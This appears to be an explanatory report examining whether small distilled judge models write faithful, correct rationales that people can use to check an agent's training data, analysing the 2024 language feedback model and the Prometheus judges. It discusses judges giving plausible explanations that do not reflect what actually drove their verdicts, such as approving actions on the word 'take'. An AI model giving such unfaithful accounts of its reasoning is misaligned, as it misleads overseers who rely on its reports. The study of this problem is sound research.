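# Explanations from small distilled judge models: are they faithful and reliable enough for people to check?

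## Judges, verdicts and rationales

In machine learning, a judge is a language model that evaluates another system's output, such as an answer to a question, a summary, code, or an action in some environment. The judge's decision, called the verdict, may be a yes or no, a score, or a preference between two answers. Many judges also write a rationale, a sentence or paragraph supporting the verdict. A judge whose verdicts select training data for an agent is also called a feedback model.

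An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, observing its surroundings and choosing an action at each one. Its policy is the model that chooses the actions. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task.

Suppose an agent in a simulated household is told to put two candles in a drawer. It goes to a countertop, finds a candle and takes it. A judge reads the instruction, the recent steps and this last action, and writes, "Yes. The player correctly takes the candle." The "Yes" is the verdict, meaning that the action was productive, and the rest is the rationale. The example is a shortened output of the language feedback model in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* by Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024). It comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where an action counts as productive if it reduces the number of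 steps left to finish the task.

### Why a model supplies the feedback

Such an environment by itself gives the agent little to learn from, because its only signal is whether the agent finished the task, and that arrives at the end of an attempt that takes about twenty steps. Liu, Zhu and colleagues note in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) that outcome rewards give every action in a trajectory the same credit. If an agent walks past the countertop six times before taking the candle, it gets the same credit for each pass as for taking the candle.

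Imitation learning avoids this by training the policy to copy an expert's actions one step at a time. But it needs an expert, and having a person correct the policy at every step is expensive. With a judge, the policy can imitate its own better actions. It attempts many tasks, the judge marks the productive actions, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat them in similar situations. Recognising that taking the candle was sensible can be easier than choosing the right action from the thirty or so available in a typical ALFWorld state.

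Each "Yes" verdict adds an action to the training set, so a mistaken "Yes" trains the policy to do something useless. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that training can amplify a judge's systematic errors when its verdicts serve as the reward. People could catch some of these errors. However, according to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents now run at too large a scale for people to grade every trajectory.

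Zhong and colleagues considered calling a large model for a verdict at every step but rejected the idea as too slow and far too expensive. More recently, Liu and colleagues trained a policy for 150 rounds, with 16 tasks per round, 8 attempts per task and up to 30 actions per attempt, for up to 576,000 verdicts in a single run. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, puts the price of judging sixteen answers with GPT-5.6, a large OpenAI model, in its reasoning mode at $0.0827, or about half a cent per answer. At that rate, the verdicts for one run could cost close to $3,000, though this estimate is rough because trajectories and chat answers differ in length. Liu and colleagues paid about $30, using a judge of undisclosed size that returns only a score.

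Size also affects price within a single family of models. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a judge that vets the actions of an airline-booking agent costs $0.0017 per task with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and $0.0003 with 0.8 billion. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) cites throughput and latency as the reasons the largest models are impractical as judges in agent pipelines.

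Distillation is the usual way to get a cheap judge. A large model, the teacher, judges a limited batch of examples once, and a small model, the student, is trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student then judges new examples without the teacher. A judge is considered small if it has up to about 14 billion parameters, and the one in the candle example has 770 million.

Researchers measure how well the student has learned by comparing its verdicts with a set of reference verdicts, often using the F1 score. F1 combines precision *P* (the share of approved actions that deserved approval) with recall *R* (the share of deserving actions that the judge approved) in the formula 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If ten actions deserve approval and the judge approves eight actions, six of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67. When the reference verdicts come from the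 teacher, a high F1 shows only that the student copies the teacher well, including its mistakes. F1 also doesn't measure the quality of the rationales, so a judge could score 0.95 even if every rationale it wrote were nonsense.

Some of the cheapest judges of 2026, the "decision models" that Subramanian describes, return a probability for each possible verdict and generate no text. But a reviewer can check a bare "Yes" only by rereading the trajectory and judging the action afresh. The hope is that a reviewer with rationales can skim them, stop at one that looks wrong, and remove the bad example before the policy trains on it. Whether that works depends on what makes a rationale good, and people conflate several different qualities when they call one good.

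### Faithful, plausible, correct, consistent

A rationale is faithful if it names what determined the verdict, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define the terms similarly in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and call it dangerous to conflate them. In their example, a court sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the persuasive explanation accompanying it is the model's real reasoning.

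A rationale is correct if its statements about the judged material are true and relevant to the task. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, use "factual" for the first condition: an explanation is factual if its content has a basis in the input. Relevance is a separate condition because a true statement may have no bearing on the task. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters. One judge prefers the better response partly because it carries the label "Under 100 Characters". The response does carry that label, but the label doesn't establish how long the advertisements are, and the judge never counted the characters.

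The last property is verdict-rationale consistency, which means that the rationale, read alone, supports the verdict it accompanies. Ye and Durrett give an example in which only this property fails. A model was asked which of two men was older. It correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, but then chose the man born in 1835.

The candle example shows how some of these properties can hold without the others. In every row of the table below, the drawer is empty and the agent takes a candle from the countertop, so the right verdict is "Yes". A reviewer would not normally know the information in the middle column.

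| What the judge writes | What determined the verdict | Faithful | Plausible | Correct | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. The player correctly takes the candle." | The task needs the candle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Yes. The player correctly takes the candle." | The word "take" in the action | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Yes. The action contains the word 'take'." | The word "take" in the action | yes | no | no: true but irrelevant | no |
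| "Yes. The player takes the second candle; the first is already in the drawer." | A misreading of the earlier steps | yes | yes | no: the drawer is empty | yes |
| "Yes. The shortest route to the goal falls from eight actions to seven." | An estimate of the steps left | yes | no, to a reader who cannot follow the count | yes | yes |
| "No. The player takes a candle, and the task needs two." | The attempt had already run very long | no | no | yes | no |

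The worrying case is a student that writes a true and convincing sentence about the candle when its verdict really depended on the word "take". This could happen because many household tasks require the agent to pick something up, so a student that learned to approve anything beginning with "take" could agree with its teacher fairly often. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct without being faithful, if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

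A reviewer cannot detect this by reading more carefully, because the judge that understood the task and the judge that reacted to "take" produced the same words about the same action. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human opinion, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers have to experiment on the judge instead, for instance by changing the input and checking whether the verdict changes. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can differ from one task or model to another.

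Distillation gives no particular reason to expect faithful rationales. A student trained on a teacher's explanations learns to write similar ones, but the training objective doesn't tie them to whatever drives the student's own verdicts. Jacovi and Goldberg use almost the same case, a text generator that learns from written explanations, as an example of explanations that are plausible without any guarantee of being faithful. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. For example, the word "take" might account for most of a verdict and the need for a candle for the rest. The rationale would then be partly faithful, and the useful question is how faithful it is and on which inputs.

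The misreading in the fourth line of the table is arguably a better kind of failure. The explanation accurately gives the reason for the verdict, although that reason is false, and a reviewer can find the error by checking what is in the drawer.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, use slightly different criteria: soundness (the stated evidence and inferences hold up), coverage (the rationale addresses the issues that matter) and decision support (what the rationale establishes is enough for the verdict). Failures of coverage are easy to miss. Suppose the agent has already put a candle in the drawer where it belongs and now takes it out again. A rationale that says the player takes the candle is true, but it leaves out the deciding fact that the candle was already in the right place.

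### Checking a verdict and predicting the next one

Which of these properties a reviewer needs depends on the task. One task is to decide whether a particular verdict is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with this decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that faithfulness is largely irrelevant. They give the example of a program that solves a maze. If the program reports only that a route to the exit exists, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can check that the route leads out without knowing how the program found it.

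For the candle, a rationale that worked like the drawn route might read: "The player takes candle 3 from countertop 1. No candle is in the drawer yet, and the task needs two." A reviewer can check each statement against the instruction or the log in a few seconds. If the statements hold, the "Yes" is right, even if the judge ignored all of them and reacted to the word "take". The judge's actual sentence is harder to check. The reviewer can look up "takes the candle", but "correctly" just repeats the verdict, so the reviewer has to read the trajectory to confirm it.

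Fok and Weld point out that an illegal path through a maze does not show that no legal path exists. Similarly, a rationale that places the candle on the wrong table gives the reviewer a reason to check the verdict again, but does not show that the verdict is wrong. A "No" is also harder to support than a "Yes", because the reviewer has to rule out every way the action might have helped.

The other job of a rationale is to help reviewers predict how the judge will behave on data that nobody has read. Reviewers will see only a few hundred rationales out of hundreds of thousands, and for these predictions they need the rationales to be faithful. A reader who believes that the judge approved the action because the task needed a candle will expect it to reject an agent that picks up a bar of soap instead. But if the verdict depended on the word "take", the judge will approve that action too.

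*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turns this into a definition. A person sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, forms a mental model from them, and uses it to infer what the model will output on other inputs. An explanation is good if it supports inferences about unseen inputs and those inferences are correct. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) isolates what the explanation adds by having a predictor guess the model's answer to a changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. In the candle example, one could change the instruction to "put two bars of soap in a drawer" and keep the action the same. The rationale suggests that the verdict will now be "No". If the judge uses the "take" shortcut, the verdict stays "Yes", and the reader would have been better off without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*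 (2026) gives negative scores when explanations mislead in this way.

Reviewers can estimate a judge's error rate by checking a random sample of its verdicts, even if its explanations are unfaithful, but the estimate holds only as long as new data resemble the sample. Training a policy on the judge's approvals changes the data. If the judge approves whatever begins with "take", the next version of the policy will take more things, and the share of mistaken approvals will grow, which the old sample could not show. Reviewers who knew what the verdicts depended on would have had some warning.

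Success at one job is poor evidence of success at the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting random content words in the text when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon do better with these highlights, because they could use them to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but the highlights would not show how the system reached its outputs. Conversely, if a judge writes "The action contains the word 'take'", an engineer would know to test the judge on the soap, but the explanation would not help a reviewer decide about the candle.

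## The 2024 language feedback model and its explanations

The claim that people can use a small judge's explanations to check an agent's training data comes from the same paper as the candle example, which Zhong and colleagues first posted in February 2024 and last revised that October. They write in the abstract that their judge can give readable feedback without a loss of performance, "allowing human verification of desirable behaviour for imitation learning". Most of their experiments are about the judge's verdicts, however. They present the explanations as an extension near the end, with one paragraph, a few samples and an extra row of scores.

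### From GPT-4's labels to a better policy

The method starts with a policy that already works fairly well. Zhong and colleagues trained it on recorded expert demonstrations (about 3,500 in ALFWorld) and wanted to improve it without collecting more. Their other two benchmarks were ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments such as testing whether aluminium foil conducts electricity, and Touchdown, in which the agent follows written directions through Google Street View images of Manhattan. A typical step offers about 1,900 plausible actions in ScienceWorld and about two in Touchdown.

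First, the policy attempts each training task once. The judge reads only text, which ALFWorld and ScienceWorld already produce. For Touchdown, Zhong and colleagues cut each street scene into square patches and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find a phrase from the directions that fits each patch. This produces descriptions such as "Straight ahead, you see a white van". They state that the method assumes an accurate description of the scene. If CLIP mislabels a patch, the judge can write an explanation that fits the description but is wrong about the street.

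The teacher is the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It receives the task and up to 20 consecutive steps, each with the agent's action and its result. It is prompted to judge whether the agent is on the right track and, if so, to list the steps that helped. Each listed step becomes a "yes" example, and every other step becomes a "no" example. If GPT-4 answers that the agent is off track, it lists no steps, so a useful action in a mostly bad stretch presumably becomes a "no" example.

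A list of step numbers is short, so one query can label 20 steps cheaply. Zhong and colleagues capped GPT-4's output at 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per benchmark. They then discarded examples until "yes" and "no" were equally common, and trained the student, a FLAN-T5 language model with 770 million parameters. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the total loss as small as possible:

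$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln f_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i, v_i, a_i)$$

For each of the *n* labelled examples, *x* is the instruction, *v* is the text of the recent observations, *a* is the action and *y* is GPT-4's label. The student *f* assigns a probability to each possible label. The cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the student assigns to GPT-4's label. If that label is "yes" and the student assigns it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the student assigns it 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. The penalty for disagreeing with GPT-4's label is therefore the same whether that label is right or wrong.

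After training, the student replaces GPT-4. The policy attempts more tasks, and the student judges every action. Zhong and colleagues add the approved actions to the demonstrations, then train the policy, another FLAN-T5 of the same size, to imitate the combined set.

The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each policy completed, over three training runs.

| Training data for the policy | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
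|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Demonstrations and actions that GPT-4 chose | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Demonstrations and actions that the student approved | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, after one round of adaptation | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |
| The same, after two rounds of adaptation | 76.5 | 50.4 | 63.5 |

Imitating the approved actions added between 1.3 and 2.2 percentage points over demonstrations alone. Using the same number of output tokens to have GPT-4 choose actions made the policy worse on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-4 was also a poor agent without training on the tasks, completing 3.0% of them in ALFWorld, 1.3% in ScienceWorld and 3.2% in Touchdown. It was evidently much better at identifying useful steps in another agent's attempt.

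The larger gains come from adaptation, in which the policy attempts tasks in the test environments and is trained to imitate the actions the student approves. One round adds 12.0 points in ALFWorld, 3.5 in ScienceWorld and 5.3 in Touchdown over training on demonstrations alone. Adaptation uses no demonstrations of the new tasks and no further calls to GPT-4, so the 770-million-parameter student's approvals alone determine which new actions the policy copies. A human check would be most valuable here, since nothing else in the procedure would catch a bad approval.

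All of these policies learned from a student model that gives verdicts without explanations. Zhong and colleagues report no completion rates for a policy trained with the student model that explains its verdicts.

### Adding explanations

To get explanations, Zhong, Misra and colleagues changed the prompt they gave GPT-4 in *Learning to Plan from Language Feedback Models*. In the fullest version, on their conference poster, they ask GPT-4 to "list the helpful steps and why", to summarise in one sentence what the player is doing, and to describe how the player could improve. The version in the paper includes the requests for a summary and improvements but not the request for reasons.

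In the sample reply, GPT-4 approves step 28 because the player finds the candles by arriving at countertop 1, and step 29 because the player takes candle 3. It also gives advice, such as not closing drawers unnecessarily. The student learns from replies like this but judges one action at a time. Zhong and colleagues show two of its outputs, both cut short: "Yes. The player successfully locates the candle…" and "Yes. The player correctly takes the candle from…"

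It is unclear how much this student writes. Zhong and colleagues say in the main text that they trained it to identify productive actions, summarise the agent's intent and suggest recovery strategies, all at once. But in the caption above the samples, they say that having the student produce summaries and suggestions is future work. The samples are consistent with the caption, since each consists of a verdict and a reason. It is safer to assume that GPT-4 wrote all three kinds of text and the student learned to write only the reasons.

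Those reasons probably cover only "yes" verdicts, because GPT-4 is prompted to explain why the helpful steps helped but not why the other steps did not. If the training data follow the prompt, the student was trained on few or no reasons for "no". Both published samples are approvals, which is consistent with this. The gap matters less for checking imitation data, because the policy is trained only on approved actions. But the explanations would give little help to a reviewer looking for good actions that the student wrongly rejected.

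The published samples are also too fragmentary for anyone to compare the explanations with the trajectory they describe. The poster and the paper give the same reasons for steps 28 and 29, but their summaries differ. In one, the player is searching the drawers for candles, and in the other, the player is gathering candles and placing them in a drawer. The paper's sample prompt for verdicts without reasons has the same task and opening, but in its step 28 the player puts candle 3 into drawer 1. These excerpts may come from different attempts, or Zhong and colleagues may have edited them for space.

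The numerical evidence for the explaining student is its F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Student (770 million parameters) | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 93.2 | 83.7 | 43.9 |
| Verdict with explanation | 92.0 | 82.5 | 42.5 |

The student scored between 1.2 and 1.4 points lower with explanations. Zhong and colleagues call this no significant degradation, which fairly describes the size of the drop, although they give no error bars for these scores. They conclude that feedback models can provide "accurate feedback interpretable to humans".

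The scores do not establish that conclusion. The reference labels are GPT-4's verdicts, so the scores show only that learning to write reasons did not much reduce the student's agreement with its teacher. They do not measure whether the reasons were true.

The Touchdown F1 score of 42.5 is low even as a measure of agreement. On a test set where half the actions deserve a "yes", a judge that approved everything would score 66.7. Zhong and colleagues balanced their training data but don't give the balance of the data behind the scores, so this comparison may not apply. They also don't report precision and recall separately. A judge with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.3 has an F1 of about 44, and so does a judge with the two values swapped. The first judge approves few actions and is usually right about them, while 70% of the second judge's approvals are wrong. The Touchdown policy improved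 somewhat, which is perhaps easier to explain if the student resembled the first judge, but we can't tell from the published numbers whether it did.

The large model also has to generate more text when it gives explanations. An entry such as "Step 28" takes a few tokens, while the sample reason for that step takes about twenty, not counting the summary and the advice. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable feedback requires more use of the large model, but they don't say how much more, or whether both students trained on the same number of examples.

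### Checks against human judgement

The paper contains no test of the explanations. Zhong and colleagues did not have anyone rate whether the student's reasons were true or relevant, and they did not change the input to see whether a stated reason had affected the verdict. They also did not study whether people could use the explanations to find mistakes, and they state in the required conference checklist that the work involves no research with human subjects. Yet they write that interpretable feedback models promote "user trust in the quality of the imitation learning data". That trust is desirable only if the data are good, and a fluent explanation could just as well raise trust in bad data.

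Zhong and colleagues are more cautious on this point in an earlier version of the paper. They warn that the large model's hallucinations could distort the judge's training, and that the judge might then encourage exploring the bathroom during a kitchen-cleaning task. They leave learning from detailed feedback with human verification to future work. In the final version, they again warn about inaccurate feedback and call for work on human verification, so the abstract's phrase is best read as describing a possible use of the explanations.

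Their one manual check was of the teacher's verdicts. They took ten excerpts of up to 20 steps from each benchmark, asked GPT-4 to list the productive steps, and decided whether each listed step really was productive. They did the same with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter open model from Meta. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated for this report from the counts using the Wilson method.

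| Benchmark | GPT-4's approvals that were right | 95% interval | Llama 2's approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22 of 22 (100%) | 85–100% | 18 of 56 (32%) |
| ScienceWorld | 38 of 49 (78%) | 64–87% | 38 of 79 (48%) |
| Touchdown | 22 of 27 (81%) | 63–92% | 24 of 62 (39%) |

Even the perfect score in ALFWorld is compatible with GPT-4 being wrong about one approval in seven. The real uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because they treat the steps as independent, although the steps come from only ten excerpts per benchmark. If GPT-4 misunderstood the task in one excerpt, it could make several errors there.

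The check also covers only approvals. Zhong and colleagues did not count the productive steps that GPT-4 failed to list, so the numbers measure its precision but not its recall. They also did not repeat the check with the student, which is the model that selects the training data. As a rough calculation for ScienceWorld, suppose that GPT-4 would have agreed with 84% of the student's approvals, in line with the F1 score, and that 78% of those shared approvals were right. Those correct shared approvals would make up about 66% of all the student's approvals. Anywhere from none to all of the 16% that GPT-4 would have rejected could also be right, so between 66% and 82% would be right overall. Even with an F1 score in the eighties, the student could therefore select a training set in which a fifth to a third of the approved actions were useless.

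This manual check is the only human verification in the paper. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, the checkers worked from lists of steps without explanations, and they could evidently judge the steps by reading the trajectories. Supporting the claim about human verification would require comparing checkers' speed and accuracy with and without explanations.

The comparison with Llama 2 shows that the choice of teacher matters a great deal. Of the 40,569 ALFWorld steps that at least one of the two models approved, both approved only 36%, and Llama 2 alone approved another 49%. In Touchdown, both approved 10%. Llama 2 tended to approve opening and closing cabinets when the task was to clean a bar of soap, and going to the bedroom when the instruction said that the substance was in the workshop. When Zhong and colleagues trained the ALFWorld policy on the demonstrations and Llama 2's approvals,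 the bad approvals made the policy worse. It completed 56.0% of the tasks, 6.6 percentage points fewer than with the demonstrations alone.

In ScienceWorld, however, the policy did almost as well with Llama 2's feedback (47.0%) as with GPT-4's (47.1%), even though more than half of Llama 2's approvals in the manual check were wrong. A better policy is therefore weak evidence that the verdicts used to train it were right. Some useless actions, such as opening an unneeded door, may do little harm when the policy copies them.

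Zhong and colleagues also compared GPT-4's feedback with computed values. GPT-4 scored partial ALFWorld attempts from 1 to 5, and a planning program with full knowledge of the environment calculated the true value of each position. The scores and true values had a linear correlation of 0.61. In a related experiment, they trained a FLAN-T5 model to estimate these values. When it was trained on states reached by a random policy, its estimates for states reached by other policies had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 with the true values. Training on states from a mixture of expert and random behaviour raised the correlation to between 0.78 and 0.85. A student may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves and reaches situations that were rare in the original attempts.

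### What the teacher knows and the student does not

GPT-4 labels each step from a window that includes the action's result and what the agent did next. According to the training formula, the student receives only the instruction, the observations so far and the action. Those observations cannot include the action's result, because the policy uses them to choose the action.

In ALFWorld, the agent cannot see what is on a countertop until it goes there. At step 28, GPT-4's input shows that the agent arrived at countertop 1 and that a candle was on it, so GPT-4 can report that the player located the candles. But the student has to judge "go to countertop 1" before the candle has appeared. Unless the agent had already seen the candle on an earlier visit, "The player successfully locates the candle" would be a guess, even though it is worded as a report.

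Training would encourage such guesses. Suppose the player makes 100 similar trips to a countertop and finds a candle on 60 of those trips, and GPT-4 approves only those 60. If nothing in the student's input distinguishes them from the other 40, the student minimises its loss by giving "yes" a probability of about 0.6. It will then approve all 100. Because it has learned to follow "yes" with an explanation that the player found the candle, 40 of its explanations would be false.

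The problem should be smaller for an action like "take candle 3 from countertop 1". The candle is already in view, and the environment supplies the list of possible actions, so the student can safely describe the outcome. The risk is mainly in actions that search for something, such as walking to a shelf or opening a drawer.

We can only infer from the published method that the explaining student doesn't see an action's result, because Zhong and colleagues don't show a complete example of the student's input. Their pseudocode is less precise than their formula. It gives the student a "verbalized observation" for each step and doesn't list the action separately, so the text could conceivably contain both the action and its result. The high ALFWorld scores also give some reason to doubt the inference. A student that had to guess what was in each cabinet would have trouble reaching an F1 of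 93.2, unless GPT-4 usually approved sensible searches whether or not they found anything.

If the inference is right, a simple fix would be to include the result of each action in the student's input, since the student judges attempts that are already over. Without that change, reviewers would have to compare every claim about an outcome with the log. A reviewer who checked the log would easily catch a false report of a candle, but someone who only skimmed the explanations would have no reason to check. Even a true report of a candle would be unfaithful, because the student could not have based its verdict on an event missing from its input.

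The student also gets information that its teacher, GPT-4, lacks. The student's input describes the 20 most recent steps, whereas GPT-4's includes only one observation from before the window. If the agent put the first candle in the drawer at step 15 and the window begins at step 21, the student's input includes that step, but GPT-4's may not show that a candle is already in place. Because the student is trained to reproduce GPT-4's labels, its training does little to encourage the use of such information, even when that information determines whether the action was useful.

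### A later test of the verdicts

*How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?* (Li and Zhong, 2025), co-written by the 2024 paper's lead author, tests model feedback more strictly. It cites the 2024 method as a use of yes-or-no feedback and compares such feedback with an optimal policy, which takes the best action in each state, so the scoring does not depend on the teacher model's judgments. Li and Zhong prompted existing models and did not train a student.

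Larger models and models trained to reason at length generally did better across six environments. On a simple grid with a cliff to avoid, accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts rose from 61% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 98% for the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek R1. But in ALFWorld, both models scored 76%, and the two models of intermediate size scored 74% and 77%.

Those ALFWorld figures may make all four models look better than they are. Li and Zhong built the test data by listing every available action in each state, about 27 on average, and most of those actions are presumably not optimal. They scored a sample of 1,000 and don't give the share of optimal actions in it. If the sample kept the original proportions, a judge that always answered "no" could have done better than any of the four.

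They also found that small models tend to call actions non-optimal, which makes their recall much worse than their precision. A judge with this bias would reject many good actions, and reviewers who read only the explanations of approved actions would never see the rejected ones.

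## How small judges are trained to write rationales

Many small judges learn to explain their verdicts by imitating a teacher model's explanations, as the student in the 2024 language feedback model did with GPT-4's. For others, researchers first discard the teacher's outputs that reach a wrong verdict. Some recent judges are trained without teacher text and learn only from whether their verdicts were right. None of these methods checks whether a rationale is true or gives the real basis of the verdict.

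### Copying the teacher word by word

In the simplest recipe, called supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's whole reply. Suppose the reply consists of the tokens *z*₁ to *z*ₜ, which include both the verdict and the rationale. The loss on one example is then:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln f_{\theta}(z_t \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is everything the judge reads, *T* is the number of tokens in the reply, and *f* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. This is the same cross-entropy loss as before, averaged over every token of the reply.

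If the verdict takes one token and the rationale takes 30, the verdict has a weight of 1/31, or about 3%, in the training loss. If the student raises its probability for the right verdict from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss summed over all the tokens falls by 0.59. The student could get the same reduction without judging any better, by making each of the 30 rationale tokens 2% more probable, for example from 0.600 to 0.612.

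The imbalance shrinks somewhat during training, because tokens that the student already predicts well add almost nothing to the loss. For example, the word "candle" is nearly certain after "The player correctly takes the". If 25 of the 30 rationale tokens have become that easy, and the other five are as hard as the verdict, the verdict accounts for a sixth of the remaining loss.

### Prometheus: explaining a score chosen in advance

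*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) used this recipe to train general-purpose judges with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The judge reads an instruction, a response, a reference answer that deserves full marks, and a rubric. The rubric describes one criterion, such as whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss, and what a response must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. The judge then writes a paragraph of feedback, followed by a marker and the score.

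GPT-4 was the teacher and wrote nearly all the training data. Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions with reference answers, and for each instruction it wrote five responses with feedback. The resulting 100,000 examples contain equal numbers of each score, and responses with different scores have similar lengths, so the student can't do well by always giving the same score or by scoring longer responses higher.

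The prompt gave GPT-4 each of these scores, so GPT-4 did no grading. The prompt asked for a response that would earn the score, feedback explaining why, and a last sentence announcing the score. The student learns the opposite order, writing the feedback first and then the score, as if the feedback had led to the score.

The feedback may still be accurate, because GPT-4 wrote the flawed response in the same reply and could describe the flaws it had put there. But the assigned scores differ from the ones GPT-4 gives when it grades. On test data made the same way but with new rubrics, scores from the same version of GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.74 with the assigned scores, while scores from the 13-billion-parameter student had a correlation of 0.86.

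The student was better than its teacher at guessing which score the teacher had been asked to illustrate. Kim and colleagues consider this natural because they trained the student on similar data. The student may have done better because it learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes when it imitates a mediocre answer. Kim and colleagues did not test for this shortcut, which would be similar to approving every action that begins with "take". The student's correlation with GPT-4's scores was only about 0.47 on responses that ordinary chatbots wrote to three other sets of questions.

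Kim and colleagues also trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter judge, each with one ingredient left out. The table shows how well each version's scores correlate with the assigned scores on the researchers' own test set and with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 chat questions.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter judge | Own test set, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.847 | 0.457 |
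| Without feedback (score only) | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Learning to write feedback made the scores clearly better on familiar material and slightly better on Vicuna Bench. This is good evidence that rationales help training. It doesn't show that any particular piece of feedback gives the reason for its score, because the extra text could have taught the student more about the task.

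The reference answer mattered more than the feedback. This is a problem for using such a judge to check an agent's actions, which rarely come with a reference. If the right action were known at every step, one could train the policy to imitate it directly, without a judge.

### Prometheus 2: conclusions presented as deliberation

*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to choosing between two responses. The five responses to each instruction form ten pairs, for a total of 200,000 new examples. In each pair, the response with the higher assigned score counted as the better one.

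They then gave GPT-4 this verdict and asked it to explain why it was right. They told it not to name the winner in the first sentence and to "try to write a reasoning process" that names it at the end. The student therefore learns from text that looks like deliberation, although GPT-4 had been given the verdict before it began writing. When such a judge discusses both sides before picking one, it is reproducing a style that was requested in GPT-4's prompt.

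The prompt also gives GPT-4 the reference answer, but forbids it to mention that answer and tells it to assume it "inherently" knows the contents. GPT-4 may then criticise both responses for leaving out a detail that appears only in the reference. Kim and colleagues include the reference among the judge's inputs in their formula for comparisons, but they tested comparisons without it. In those tests, a judge that had learned to point out missing details would have had to recall them or invent them. The candle student had the same problem when it had to report what was on a countertop before the agent arrived.

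Five annotators checked 200 of the new training examples. They found that 99.5% of the explanations fitted the verdict and 98.5% suited the criterion. In 88% of cases they preferred the new explanation to the two existing pieces of feedback joined together. These checks covered consistency, relevance and usefulness, but the annotators were not asked whether the explanations' statements about the responses were true.

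Kim and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to give scores and another to make comparisons. They then merged the copies into one judge. In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average of the two sets of parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{score}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{compare}}$$

The chosen version of merging randomly drops some of each copy's changes and scales up the rest before averaging. Merging raised the correlation with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench from 0.54 for the scoring copy to 0.67, but made little difference on MT Bench, another set of chat questions (0.56 before and 0.55 after). The merged judge had no further training, so if either copy had learned to base its verdicts on its feedback, the merged judge would keep that connection only as far as averaging preserved it.

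The merged judge agreed with people moderately well when it had a reference answer. On FLASK, a benchmark that includes human scores, its correlation with those scores was 0.55, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4. Without the reference answer, the merged judge's correlation fell to 0.43.

The judge's output also varies from run to run, because it picks each token partly at random. In the first Prometheus paper, judges with the randomness turned off could not write meaningful feedback. When Kim and colleagues ran the merged judge three times on the same responses, its scores agreed at 0.60 on Vicuna Bench and 0.53 on MT Bench, where 1 is perfect agreement. A reviewer who checks one rationale has therefore checked only one of several the judge might have written, possibly with different scores.

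### How a copied reason comes apart from the verdict

A teacher's rationale describes, at best, the teacher's own decision. In the Prometheus data, GPT-4 explained decisions it had been given. In both cases, the student has to learn its own method of producing the verdict, and any method that predicts the teacher's tokens lowers the loss.

For a judge that writes the verdict *v* first and the rationale *r* after it, the summed loss splits into two parts:

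$$-\ln f_{\theta}(v \mid x) \;-\; \ln f_{\theta}(r \mid x, v)$$

The student can lower the verdict part of its loss with the "take" shortcut. It can lower the rationale part by learning the template "The player correctly takes the …" and copying the object's name from the action. Neither part of the loss increases if the verdict and the rationale depend on different features of the input.

Writing the rationale first does not rule this out. The word "take" could lead the student to start an approving sentence, and that sentence could lead it to answer "Yes". The verdict would then depend on the rationale, but the word "take" would have determined both.

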